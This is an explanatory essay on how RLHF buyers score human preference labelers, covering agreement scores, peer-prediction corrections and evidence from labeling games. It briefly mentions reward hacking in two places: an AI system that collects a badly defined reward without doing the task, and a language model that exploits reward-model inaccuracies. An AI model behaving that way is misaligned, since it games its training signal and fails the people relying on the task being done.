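# Scoring human preference labelers by agreement with the group and by reduction of model uncertainty

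## Preference labels, and why the people who give them are scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does, whereas older methods rely on a reward rule that an engineer writes in advance. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to two 2011 papers on learning from comparisons between behaviors. They argue that RLHF is useful because success in many tasks is hard to define, and a system optimized against a badly defined reward often collects the reward without doing the task. With language models, the judgments are mostly preference labels, in which a person (the labeler) reads two responses to the same prompt and reports which is better.

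A company that buys preference labels usually has no correct answers to check them against, so economists and computer scientists have looked for scores that don't need any. An agreement score gives a labeler points when her answer matches another labeler's or the group's. An information gain score gives her points according to how much her label reduces the model's uncertainty. The behavior that either score rewards depends on how the labels are produced and used.

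### From a label to a reward model

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes the usual labeling screen, which shows a conversation, two candidate replies, and a scale on which the labeler marks her preference. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale has no option for a tie. Developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training on it. Labelers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, instead ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine responses provides 36 pairwise comparisons. Because these labels record only which response is better, the preferred response may still be wrong.

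Most of this work goes through outside vendors. Lambert describes a small contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. He expects the buyer to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers through data platforms.

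The labels train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The standard link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952. If the model gives the two responses the rewards r_A and r_B, the formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

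Suppose r_A is 2.1 and r_B is 1.0. The gap is 1.1, e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the predicted probability that the labeler prefers A is 1/1.33, or 75%. Rewards of 12.1 and 11.0 would give the same prediction because only the gap matters, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course. Training adjusts the model to make the labels it receives as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which here is 0.29 if the labeler chose A and 1.39 if she chose B. The strength of a label's effect on the gap is one minus that probability, so a B label has three times the effect of an A label. A careless label that contradicts a correct ranking therefore affects the gap more than a label that confirms it.

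The damage depends on the kind of carelessness. If careful labelers choose A in 75% of pairs like this one, the fitted gap settles at 1.1. If one label in five is instead a coin flip, the share of A falls to 70% and the gap to about 0.85. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but with less confidence. If that fifth instead comes from someone who always picks the longer response, and A is longer, the share of A rises to 80% and the gap to about 1.39. The model then learns the labeler's habit and gives A extra credit for length.

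Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In rejection sampling, the language model writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and the best ones become new training examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards, with a penalty for straying far from the original model. Without the penalty, the language model will exploit any inaccuracy in the rewards. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the labeled pairs without a separate reward model (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*), but the labels matter just as much.

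### Why the buyer cannot simply check

The buyer receives an A or a B, and an A that follows five minutes of reading looks the same as an A that follows none. Marking every label would mean doing all the work again. Marking a sample is the obvious compromise, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how large the sample would have to be. They asked how many of one annotator's labels an expert must inspect to tell a fully committed annotator from a less committed one, and they made the calculation generous by letting the inspector know the true share of people who prefer each response. On three of four preference datasets the answer was still 100 to 500 labels, because most of the pairs were close calls on which careful and careless labels look alike. The fourth dataset, with clearer pairs, needed far fewer. For an annotator who produces perhaps a thousand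 labels a week, that is a large part of the output. A buyer who can afford so much expert time could have the experts do the labeling, and would then have to find someone to assess the experts. (Test questions with known answers are cheaper, but they cover only the pairs that have known answers.)

Close calls are one difficulty, and the other is that two careful people can disagree about the same pair without either being at fault. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which appears in many labeling instructions. One annotator might read it as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as something to act on, and each can be consistent. A label that differs from an inspector's own is therefore weaker evidence of bad work than a wrong answer in arithmetic would be.

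The buyer also can't judge an annotator's labels by waiting to see how well the final model performs. Liu and colleagues call that performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy" guide to any one annotator's effort. The developer pools labels from many annotators, often adds comparisons made by an AI system, and trains on the mixture. The developer then tests the model on dozens of measures but can't tell whose labels changed the scores.

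The buyer can therefore compare a label only with the labels other people gave and with the model's current predictions. Agreement scores use the other labels, and information gain uses the predictions.

### Three failures

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) models crowd work in general, from flagging adult content to students grading one another. In the model, a worker decides whether to make an effort, forms an evaluation, and then chooses what to report, and a label can go wrong at each step. Her evaluation is right half the time if she makes no effort, and with some higher probability, called her proficiency, if she makes full effort. Her report may or may not depend on that evaluation.

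A labeler may not read the responses. She may pick at random or follow a fixed habit, such as choosing the longer one, which takes no effort and may look plausible. She may also read them and report something other than what she concluded. If matching other labelers earns points, a labeler who finds B better but expects everyone else to say A has a reason to report A. Rawat also describes labelers with an ideological motive, who would misreport to push the model their way even if nobody scored them. Finally, a labeler may read the responses and report her conclusion truthfully, but be mistaken.

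Honest error is the hardest of these for a score to correct, because scoring works through incentives and an honest labeler already wants to get it right. A score can induce her to read more closely and help the buyer find out who judges well, but some errors have other causes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, in which longer answers look more helpful than they are, among the common ones. Beliefs about the AI system can also change the preferences an honest labeler gives. In a human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), showing people a single video of what the agent could really do significantly shifted the preferences they then gave.

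Ghafouri and colleagues would add a case that doesn't fit neatly into any of the steps, in which the labeler has no preference and answers because an answer is required. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is evidence against the idea that careless answers cancel out in a large group, although it doesn't establish which verdict was better. They also grant that many ordinary comparisons, those with a clear difference in quality, probably rest on stable preferences.

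### What points are, and what they buy

Points are numbers that a fixed rule assigns to a labeler's reports. The rule may use her reports, other people's reports and the model's predictions, but never the true answer, which nobody has. Points have no value in themselves, and the same rule can have quite different effects depending on what the total is used for.

Points can be a game score, shown as a number or a place on a leaderboard, with no other consequence. They then matter only as much as the labeler cares about them. Points can also be a reputation that controls access to work, so that a labeler below some cutoff gets fewer tasks or none. In that case, a labeler far above the cutoff can try less hard without losing work. Dasgupta and Ghosh mention a similar problem with the screening tests that platforms set before admitting workers. They report a concern from the online-education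 company Udacity that a student who tries hard on the screening assignment may stop trying once she has qualified. Or points can be exchanged for money at some rate per point, as in Dasgupta and Ghosh's own scheme. Raising the rate does not change which report earns the most, but it can make reading worth the effort, provided that reading earns more points than not reading.

### Signals, reports and equilibria

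In the theory of these scores, a labeler's signal is what she privately concludes from reading a pair, and her report is what she submits. She reports honestly when the two are the same. A peer is another labeler whose report on the same pair the rule uses to score hers.

A labeler's points depend on what her peers report, so her best report depends on theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing alone. A scoring rule has a truthful equilibrium if no labeler gains by misreporting while the others report honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh also require that no labeler gains by skipping the reading. In an uninformative equilibrium, the labelers ignore what they read, and none of them gains by changing alone. For example, if labelers earn points for matching and everyone always writes A, a labeler who starts to read carefully can only lose points, because any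 B she writes will match nobody.

The same rule can have both equilibria, so proving that honesty is one of them does not show that labelers will be honest. It therefore matters a good deal which equilibrium pays them more.

### The running example

In a hypothetical large batch of pairs, response A is always longer than response B. A is better in 80% of the pairs and B in the other 20%. A careful reader identifies the better response with probability 0.75, whether it is A or B, and her mistakes on any given pair are independent of other readers'. This example uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's structure, with numbers added.

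How often does a careful and honest reader report A? She does so when A is better and she sees it, and when B is better and she misses it:

0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65.

So she reports A in 65% of pairs and B in 35%. Two careful readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, and this works out the same whether A or B is the better response:

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625.

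They agree on 62.5% of pairs. Splitting the total by what each of them reports gives the full picture.

| | Second reader reports A | Second reader reports B |
|---|---|---|
| First reader reports A | 46.25% | 18.75% |
| First reader reports B | 18.75% | 16.25% |

Someone who writes A every time without reading labels about 80% of the pairs correctly, while the careful reader labels about 75% correctly. Even with an answer key, a buyer who only counted correct answers would rank the person who didn't read above the one who did.

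An honest report gives what the reader concludes from the pair itself, even when the base rate favors the other answer. Suppose the careful reader knows the 80% figure, reads a pair and concludes B. She reaches that conclusion on 35% of all pairs, and it is correct on 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% of all pairs, so A is still the better bet, at 57%. B is nevertheless the honest report, because the buyer can supply the base rate without her and is paying for what her reading adds. Two independent B reports on the same pair lower the chance that A is better to 31%, which reverses the verdict, but the buyer never learns this if both readers first adjust their answers to A.

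All of this assumes that one response in each pair is truly better, for every reader, even though nobody observes which one. Dasgupta and Ghosh state this assumption explicitly, for tasks such as spotting adult content. Liu and colleagues deny that preference labels typically have such a true answer. If one reader wants comfort and another wants facts, "right with probability 0.75" has no clear meaning, and the two may disagree without either being mistaken.

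## Points for giving the same answer as the group

The simplest agreement score gives a labeler one point when her answer matches someone else's and none otherwise. Computer scientists call it output agreement, after a type of online game that collects data from people who play for fun. Law and von Ahn explain in *Input-Agreement* that both players in such a game receive the same input, such as a picture, and must produce the same output without communicating. One sentence is enough to explain the rule to a labeler. Its weakness is that the answer most likely to match sometimes differs from the one she reached by reading.

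### Whom the labeler has to match

A rule can compare the labeler with one peer, with the majority, or with an aggregate that leaves her out. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the one-peer version, in which her score is the share of questions on which the two reports match. If more than two people labeled the batch, the rule picks her peer at random. MajorMiner, a music game that Law and von Ahn describe, instead compares a player's tags with those that all previous players entered for the same clip.

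Leaving the labeler out of the group matters because otherwise she is partly compared with herself. Suppose three people label a pair, and the rule compares each of them with the majority of the three. If the other two disagree, the labeler's own vote decides the majority, and she gets the point whatever she answers. In the running example, two careful readers disagree on 37.5% of pairs, so a labeler grouped with them gets the point automatically on more than a third of pairs. Someone who flips a coin would match a single careful reader half the time but would match this majority 68.75% of the time, which is enough for a buyer who admits anyone with two matches in three.

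With equal votes, a labeler gets the same free points for reporting A or B, so they don't change which report earns more, but they make the score a poorer measure of her work. The problem is worse if some votes count more than others. A buyer might give extra weight to labelers with good records, and a labeler with enough weight would then be scored mostly against her own vote, which would improve her record further. On a pair that only she labeled, she would always match the aggregate. The buyer can avoid this by scoring each labeler against an aggregate of the other labelers' reports and giving half a point if those reports tie.

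### What happens in the running example

Suppose a careful reader in the running example finds B better. Because A is better in 80% of all pairs and she is right only 75% of the time, A is still the better response with probability 0.571. An honest peer reports A if A is better and he sees it, or if B is better and he misses it:

0.571 × 0.75 + 0.429 × 0.25 = 0.536.

She matches him with probability 0.464 if she reports B, as she concluded, and 0.536 if she reports A. The difference is bigger under a rule that compares her with a larger group. The majority of three honest peers says A with probability 0.549. The majority of a very large group is almost always right, so it says A with probability 0.571, the probability that A is better.

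A labeler who finds A better expects a peer to say A with probability 0.71, so she should report A too. Labelers earn the most by writing A whatever they conclude, so they have no reason to read the pairs. The table gives the number of matches per 100 pairs for each habit.

| The labeler's habit | Against one honest reader | Against the majority of a large honest group | Against people who always write A |
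|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reads and reports honestly | 62.5 | 75 | 65 |
| Always writes A | 65 | 80 | 100 |

When everyone else is honest and the rule uses a single peer, always writing A gains only 2.5 points per 100 pairs over honest reading. A conscientious labeler might ignore that, but the gain grows as more labelers always write A. If half of them already do, an honest reader matches a random peer on about 64% of pairs, and someone who always writes A matches on 82.5%. In the uninformative equilibrium, where everyone writes A, agreement is 100%, compared with 62.5% in a group of honest readers. A buyer who takes agreement as a sign of quality would rate these labels highly, but the reward model would learn from them only that the longer response is always preferred.

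Zhang and colleagues say that output agreement encourages people to over-report the majority signal, and they give the condition under which it doesn't. Signals are self-dominating if a labeler, whatever she concludes, thinks her own conclusion is the one her peer most likely reached. For every answer s and every other answer t, this requires

P(peer's signal is s, given that hers is s) > P(peer's signal is t, given that hers is s).

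If this condition holds, truthful reporting is an equilibrium under plain agreement scoring. The running example does not meet the condition, because a reader who finds B thinks a peer found B with probability 0.464 and A with probability 0.536.

In examples of this kind, the condition depends only on p, the share of pairs in which A is better, and q, the reader's accuracy, both above one half. If she judges B better, A is still more likely to be better when p(1 − q) > (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p > q. Her peers lean toward whichever response is more likely to be better, so the same comparison determines which answer earns her the most, whether she is scored against one peer or a majority. Honesty therefore earns the most only when careful readers are right more often than someone who always answers A.

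It follows that the same labeler, with the same skill, should be honest on one batch and dishonest on another. If A were better in 70% of pairs instead of 80%, a reader who found B would match a peer with probability 0.531 by saying so. A buyer could try to bring this about by choosing pairs of similar length. Even then, the uninformative equilibrium would remain and would still pay everyone 100%. (Corrected agreement scores remove the advantage by subtracting the matches that a labeler could expect without reading.)

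### Games that gave points for matching on preferences

Three games from 2009 applied output agreement to preferences. They give some evidence of how people behave under this rule, but players made quick judgments about pictures and web pages, and comparing two long AI responses takes much more reading.

The largest body of published data comes from Picture This, a Microsoft game described in *Learning Consensus Opinion* (Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, 2009). The game paired strangers at random and showed both a search query, such as "microphone", with the same set of images in different orders. Each player chose the image they thought best fitted the query. The first round had three images. If the players chose the same image, each earned as many points as there were images on the screen, and the next round had one more image, up to nine. If they chose different images, they earned nothing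 and the next round had one fewer, down to two. The game ended after two minutes or at 100 points, and registered players could exchange their points for T-shirts, software and computer hardware.

Prizes attracted cheats, who had their own discussion boards. The two players saw the images in different orders, so if both always chose the first one, they would do no better than chance. Players earned no points for agreeing that no image was good, since otherwise everyone could have said so every time. Pairs of programs clicking at random were harder to stop. With k images, they would match one time in k and earn k points for each match, so they would average one point a round regardless of the number of images, and they could play rounds quickly. The designers added puzzles that are hard for programs to solve, software to detect unnatural play, and a few test queries with an obvious best image.

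Over 34 days the game collected about 18 million preferences between pairs of images, for 427 queries. (Choosing one image out of five counts as four preferences.) Human partners agreed in 49% of rounds in one half of the data and 50% in the other; random clicking would have produced 28% agreement. Bennett and colleagues ranked the images using one set of players' choices and predicted the choices of a separate set. Their better models made about a third as many errors as the search engine's own ranking. They tested the models only on choices both partners had agreed on, so the error rate measures how well one crowd's consensus predicts another's. For 60 of the queries they also compared the players' ranking with professional editors' ratings. Kendall's tau, a common measure of how similar two rankings are, was 0.67, which they considered in line with the editors' quality.

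Another of their results counts against using agreement as a filter. They trained each of three models twice, first on matching answers only and then on all the answers. All three did better with all the answers, even though the test still consisted of agreed choices. For the model closest to Bradley-Terry, the error relative to the search engine fell from 0.345 to 0.334. The full data set was also much larger, so volume may explain the improvement. But the labels that had earned no points at least did no harm, and a buyer who discarded them would have ended up with a worse model.

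*Thumbs-Up* (Dasdan, Drome and Kolay, 2009) tested a much smaller game of the same name on engineers at Yahoo. Two players saw a query and pictures of two web pages, and earned 60 points each time they chose the same page as more relevant. In a week, 52 people played 1,223 games on 20 queries, averaging just under 15 seconds a game. Almost all players agreed with their partners in more than half of their games. Two players choosing at random would also agree half the time, so this is weak evidence that the players were reading.

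The quality of the Thumbs-Up rankings depended heavily on how the designers combined the players' choices. A standard method, which minimizes the total number of disagreements, did worse than the search engine. Two formulas the designers devised came within 1% of a ranking by professional judges and beat the search engine by up to 8%. At least one of the two also used gains taken from the judges' own ratings, which biases the comparison in its favor. The formula that used only the players' choices came within 1% of the search engine.

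### Asking what the partner would prefer

In *Matchin* (2009), two players instead saw a pair of images, and each clicked on the one they thought the other would prefer. The game's designers combined millions of these judgments, from tens of thousands of players, into a single ranking of all the images.

With this question, the labeler earns points by following her instructions. A player who chose the image she thought second best because she expected her partner to choose it was misreporting in Picture This, but is following the rules in Matchin. Her click now records a prediction of her partner's preference instead of her own preference. Her partner is predicting too, so she gets the point when their predictions match.

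In the running example, the change would make the labels uninformative. Readers expect a peer to choose A whether they find A or B better themselves. Asked what a peer would choose, they all truthfully answer A, and the buyer can't tell which response each reader prefers. A reward model trained on such answers would learn what people expect others to prefer, which for AI responses might mean length, confidence or a polished format. Forecasts are the right thing to collect for some purposes, such as choosing popular pictures for a photo site's front page, where one visitor's unusual taste is of little use. But a developer who wants to know which response is better needs the reader's own conclusion, particularly if the reader has noticed an error that most people would miss.

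Matchin's players do not seem to have suppressed their own tastes entirely. Its designers could predict a player's gender with high probability from the player's choices on a specially selected set of images. If all the players had made the same forecasts, their choices would not have differed by gender. Personal preference may survive because people use their own reactions to guess other people's, or because they forget which question they are answering.

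### Does it improve the labels?

A buyer might still accept some bias toward the expected answer if points made people work harder. *Systematic Analysis of Output Agreement Games* (Huang and Fu, 2012) tested this on 150 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker earned five cents for rating 20 pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 on how similar they were in meaning. Thirty workers used a plain labeling page. The others each used one of four pages that added feedback on how close their answers were to another worker's. Some of these pages also added an apparent partner, a game, or both.

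The game compared each answer with a randomly chosen earlier worker's. An exact match earned five points, with more for a streak of matches, and a near miss earned two. An answer more than one step away lost five. The page also showed a leaderboard. Huang and Fu counted a label as high quality if it was less than one step from a reference answer. Of the labels from the full game, 68% were high quality, compared with 59% from the plain page. The game without the apparent partner did equally well, at 69%. Feedback alone produced 62%, which Huang and Fu could not distinguish from the plain page's result. Workers also liked the full game more. Of those who played it, 37% said they would do the task again without pay, compared with 7% of those who used the plain page.

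This is evidence for agreement points, but the test favored them. The reference answers were averages of five other workers' ratings, so a worker who got better at guessing what people usually say would also have scored well. Huang and Fu also dropped five of the 20 pairs because the majority of their own workers had disagreed with the reference, so the popular answer was the correct one on every pair they kept (they report similar results with all 20). The experiment also introduced the points and the leaderboard together, so it doesn't show whether workers improved because the rule rewarded matching or because they enjoyed competing.

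Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared a wider range of social and financial schemes in an experiment on an online labor market. The workers did content analysis, answering set questions about some material. Overall, they did better than chance, although the results varied considerably with the difficulty of the task. Workers were more accurate under the schemes that asked them to think in advance about how their peers would respond and attached money to this. Most of the other schemes had only weak effects. Workers in India did significantly worse than workers in the United States under every scheme.

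Thinking about peers improved accuracy here, but in the running example it leads a reader away from what she found. This is probably because the tasks differ. When most people who look at the material will find the same answer, predicting their answers requires looking at it too. Preference labeling is like this when one response is clearly better. When the choice is close, or many labelers share a habit such as choosing the longer response, a labeler can predict her peers' labels without reading closely or at all.

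### Matching without looking

*Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) tests this possibility with a program that plays the ESP Game without using the picture. In this game, the best known of the output-agreement games, two strangers type words for the same picture and score when they enter the same word. The screen also lists off-limits words, which no longer count because earlier players agreed on them. The program used these words to calculate which word people were most likely to add next. Given "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck".

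In 205 games with human partners, the program found a match on 69% of the pictures, and on 81% of the pictures that had at least one off-limits word. The matching word usually came second or third on the human player's own list, so the program did not depend on strange or desperate guesses. The words people agreed on were often very general. More than 10% of the off-limits words were colors, and 81% of pictures with the label "guy" also had the label "man". A player who recognizes an oak has little reason to type "oak", because "tree" or "green" is far more likely to match.

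The blind program's advantage appears to have come from the off-limits words, which were earlier answers shown on the screen. Of the 1,335 pictures it was given, 1,105 had such words. If it matched on 81% of those and 69% overall, it matched on only about one in ten of the remaining 230. A preference label has only two possible values, though, so a program that chose at random would match half the time with no clues, and one that could measure the length of the responses would often do better.

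A theoretical result suggests that the human players' preference for common words was good play, even if it may also have been laziness. Jain and Parkes (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose*, modeled a version of the game without off-limits words, in which every match earns the same and players want to match as early as possible. Each player first decides how widely to search for words, and then in what order to type them. If a player's partner types common words first, the player does best to do the same. If she replaces the rarer words on her list with common ones, her chance of an early match can rise but never fall. Searching only among common words is therefore the best reply even to a partner who searches widely. The proof does not assume that searching takes any effort, so the result does not depend on players being lazy. When Jain and Parkes assumed instead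 that players preferred to match on rare words, this strategy was no longer an equilibrium in general.

Players of an early version of TagATune, a music game, felt the same pressure. Law and von Ahn saw them struggle to match on sound clips. For example, one player would type "traffic" and the other "cars on a street". The players found no good strategy except to use the most general words they could, such as "music", or to rely on luck. They passed on 36% of the clips.

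Robertson and colleagues proposed giving more points for words that were harder for their model to predict, and hiding the off-limits words. Google's version of the game already gave 50 to 150 points depending on how specific a word was, but the difference in points hardly affected the choice of first word. A program playing for points chose the same first word as a program playing for matches 95% of the time.

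### When the group's answer is visible

Off-limits words gave the program a clue to the next answer. Labelers who can see the group's answer can match it by copying. Suppose 21 people label a pair in the running example, and the last 20 can see what the first one wrote. If they all copy it, they all get full agreement scores, but the buyer receives 21 identical labels that are right 75% of the time, no better than one reader's label. The majority of 21 people who read independently would be right more than 99% of the time.

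Community Notes, a live system on the social network X, has this problem. Its users write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. An algorithm combines the ratings and gives a note the status Helpful or Not Helpful once enough people of different views have rated it. A rater's "rating impact" goes up when her rating matches the note's eventual status and down when it doesn't. New contributors must reach an impact of 5 before they can write notes.

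Because a note's status is public, a newcomer could earn her five points by finding notes that already had a status and agreeing with it. The rules in X's documentation for Community Notes' *contributor scores*, as of 2024, prevent this. A rating counts toward a rater's helpfulness score only if she made it before the note first received a status other than "Needs More Ratings". For notes from before May 18, 2022, only the first five ratings count, because the system assigned no status until a note had five. Social Media Today quoted the company advising people who wanted more impact to look for notes that still needed ratings.

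A note's status can also reverse from Helpful to Not Helpful, or the other way, and then every rating from before the latest reversal counts. Someone who copied the first status then has a mismatch on her record, and someone who disagreed with it gets credit. This gives contributors a modest reason to challenge a status they think is wrong, if they expect enough other people to eventually agree.

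Late ratings still help determine the note's status but do not add to the rater's impact score. Community Notes can therefore use the opinions of people who arrive late without rewarding anyone for copying. Early ratings also count toward the status, so a rater's score depends partly on her own vote. This makes little difference with many raters, but on a note with five ratings her vote is a fifth of the total. The timing rule also doesn't stop raters from predicting the outcome. A rater can choose which notes to rate, and the safest way to raise her score is to pick those whose outcome she can guess before anyone else has voted.

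## Correcting agreement scores for answers given without reading

Plain agreement scoring can reward a labeler for always writing A. Economists and computer scientists have spent two decades designing scores that remove this advantage, so that a labeler gains only from agreement that comes from reading.

Drazen Prelec published an early scoring rule of this kind, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. It asks each person for an answer and a forecast of what other people will answer. A year later Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described the peer-prediction method, which gave the field its name. Zhang and colleagues point out that whoever runs the 2005 rule has to know beforehand how people's signals are correlated, and a buyer of preference labels rarely does. The forecasts collected under Prelec's rule supply some of that knowledge. Dasgupta and Ghosh found another source in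 2013. If each labeler answers a batch of similar questions, her answers to the rest of the batch show how often she would match a peer by chance. Most later rules use batches in this way.

### Paying more for the rarer answer

The peer truth serum, which Radanovic, Faltings and a colleague developed, keeps the plain matching rule but changes the prize. If the labeler and her peer both report the answer s, she earns

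1 / R(s),

where R(s) is the share of reports that give the answer s. If they differ, she earns nothing.

Honest readers in the running example report A on 65% of pairs and B on 35%, so a match on A earns 1/0.65 = 1.54 points and a match on B earns 1/0.35 = 2.86. A reader who finds B still thinks her peer is more likely to say A, but she expects 0.464 × 2.86 = 1.33 points for reporting B and 0.536 × 1.54 = 0.82 for reporting A. A reader who finds A expects 1.09 points for reporting A and 0.82 for reporting B. Honest reporting has the higher expected score in both cases. Someone who doesn't read expects exactly 1 point whichever answer she gives, because a match on B is less likely but earns proportionally more points.

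The condition for this is weaker than the one for plain agreement. Signals are self-predicting if, for every answer s and every other answer t,

P(peer's signal is s, given that hers is s) > P(peer's signal is s, given that hers is t).

A peer must be more likely to find B when the labeler finds B than when she finds A, but B doesn't have to be the peer's most likely answer. The running example easily meets this condition, since the probability that a peer finds B is 0.464 when the labeler finds B and 0.288 when she finds A.

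In the version that Zhang and colleagues analyze, everyone knows the shares R in advance. If the buyer takes them from an earlier batch and holds them fixed, the labelers can score 2.86 points a pair by all writing B. The buyer can prevent this by recalculating the shares from the current batch. When everyone writes B, its share is 100% and each match scores 1 point, less than the 1.18 that honest readers average.

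### Subtracting the matches that need no reading

Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract the chance matches directly. The rule compares the labeler's report on a pair with her peer's report on the same pair, and then with her peer's report on a different pair:

score = 1 if the reports on the same pair match − 1 if her report matches his on the other pair.

A labeler learns nothing about one pair by reading another, so a match between two labelers' answers on different pairs can only come from how often each of them uses that answer. Correlated agreement, the 2016 extension to questions with more than two answers, also counts two different answers as a match if they occur together more often on the same question than on different questions. With two answers and honest readers who agree more often than chance, it reduces to the formula above.

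A reader who finds B in the running example expects a score of 0.464 − 0.35 = 0.114 for reporting B and 0.536 − 0.65 = −0.114 for reporting A. If she finds A, she expects 0.062 for reporting A and −0.062 for reporting B. Always writing A has an expected score of 0.65 − 0.65 = 0, and if everyone writes A, everyone scores 1 − 1 = 0. The uninformative equilibrium still exists, but it no longer scores higher than honest reporting, which averages 0.08.

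The average can be written in terms of p, the share of pairs in which A is better, the labeler's accuracy q, and her peer's accuracy r:

expected score = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)(2r − 1).

Plain agreement rewarded honesty only if q was at least as large as p. With the correction, the expected score is positive whenever both readers are right more than half the time. It also rises in proportion to skill and effort. With peers who are right 75% of the time, a reader who is right 90% of the time earns 0.128. A reader as accurate as the peers earns 0.08 by reading every pair, and 0.04 by reading half and guessing the rest. The weakness is that the score is proportional to p(1 − p), which is small when one option is nearly always better. If A were better in 95% of pairs, honest readers would average only 0.024, so a buyer would have to pay a lot per point to make reading worthwhile.

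### Fixing the number of As and Bs

Zhang and colleagues proposed a third kind of correction, enforced agreement, in 2025. The buyer decides in advance how many As and Bs will count in a labeler's batch, say 65 and 35 out of 100. If she reports more As than that, the rule picks the surplus As at random and turns them into Bs, and then it counts matches as plain agreement does. (The buyer can still train the reward model on her original reports.)

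If a labeler answers A on all 100 pairs without reading them, the rule changes 35 of her answers, chosen at random, to B. She then matches an honest peer on 65% of the remaining As and 35% of the new Bs, or 54.5 pairs on average. An honest reader, who usually has only a few answers changed, matches on about 62. A labeler gains nothing by adding extra As because the rule removes As at random to compensate, including some from pairs where she really found A better.

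The table gives the expected score per pair under each rule. The scores for the peer truth serum hold if the buyer recalculates the shares from the batch.

| | Plain agreement | Peer truth serum | Correlated agreement | Enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reader, honest peer | 0.625 | 1.18 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Always writes A, honest peer | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.545 |
| Everyone always writes A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.65 |

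The last entry is a reason for caution, because Zhang and colleagues' proof that honesty is best under enforced agreement assumes that the peer is honest and signals are self-predicting. If the peer always writes A and the rule changes only the answers of the labeler it is scoring, she matches on 65 of 100 pairs whatever she does, slightly more than honest readers get. In the running example, a buyer can avoid this by enforcing 50 As and 50 Bs. If everyone writes A, each labeler then gets 50 matches, while honest readers get about 56. The buyer also doesn't need to know the true shares to enforce an even split.

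Over 100 pairs, an honest reader under plain agreement expects 62.5 matches, and someone who guesses A 65% of the time expects 54.5. Chance typically moves the reader's total by about 5, so the guesser will sometimes score higher. Zhang and colleagues define a score's sensitivity as the change in its expected value with effort, divided by its standard deviation. They compared versions of the rules under which honesty is still the best strategy for someone who cares only about passing a cutoff, as with a threshold bonus. In their simulations with two possible answers, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the rules that work under the weaker condition, except when each answer's share was within about three percentage points of half, where the peer truth serum did better. The adjusted version of correlated agreement was much less sensitive because it uses two questions for every comparison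 and the penalty question carries no information about effort, so in effect only a quarter of the questions count.

Enforced agreement has a narrower guarantee for questions with more than two answers. Honesty still gives the highest expected score if the buyer knows the correlations between signals, but a labeler who cares about something other than the expected score may gain by misreporting.

### Asking for a forecast as well

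The Bayesian truth serum works on a single question, without a batch. In a 2012 variant, the robust Bayesian truth serum of Witkowski and Parkes, a forecast takes the place of the frequencies a batch would supply. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) sets out the variant's payment rule. Each labeler reports A or B and forecasts the share of people who will report A. To score one labeler, the rule takes a second labeler's forecast, raises it by a small amount if the labeler being scored reported A or lowers it by the same amount if she reported B, and scores the adjusted forecast against a third labeler's report. A forecast p earns 2p − p² if the third labeler reports A and −p² if he reports B, so a forecast equal to the true probability has the highest expected score. The labeler being scored earns the adjusted forecast's score plus the score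 of her own forecast.

Suppose a reader in the running example finds B. The other forecaster predicts that 71% of people will say A if he found A, and 54% if he found B. Neither forecast takes her reading into account. Given both readings, the chance that a third reader says A is 65% if he found A, because the two readings cancel out, and 40% if he found B. His forecast is too high either way, so she wants the rule to lower it, which it does if she reports B. By the same reasoning, a reader who finds A always wants the forecast raised.

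This method requires every labeler to give a probability for every pair as well as a label. That takes longer, and people who judge writing well may not be good at estimating percentages. But thinking about other people's answers might itself make labelers more accurate, as it seems to have done in the experiment by Shaw and colleagues.

### Why comparisons need their own rule

Corrections that use a batch assume that its questions are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is plausible for unrelated pictures that people check for adult content, but it fails when a labeler compares several responses to the same prompt. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z will probably prefer X to Z, so the answers are not independent.

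Another problem with preference labels is that "A" may not mean anything. In the running example, A is always the longer response, so the frequency of A measures how often people favor length. But real labeling software can put the responses in random order. Each position then wins half the time, and any two reports on different pairs match half the time, so correlated agreement only subtracts the same half point from everybody's plain agreement score.

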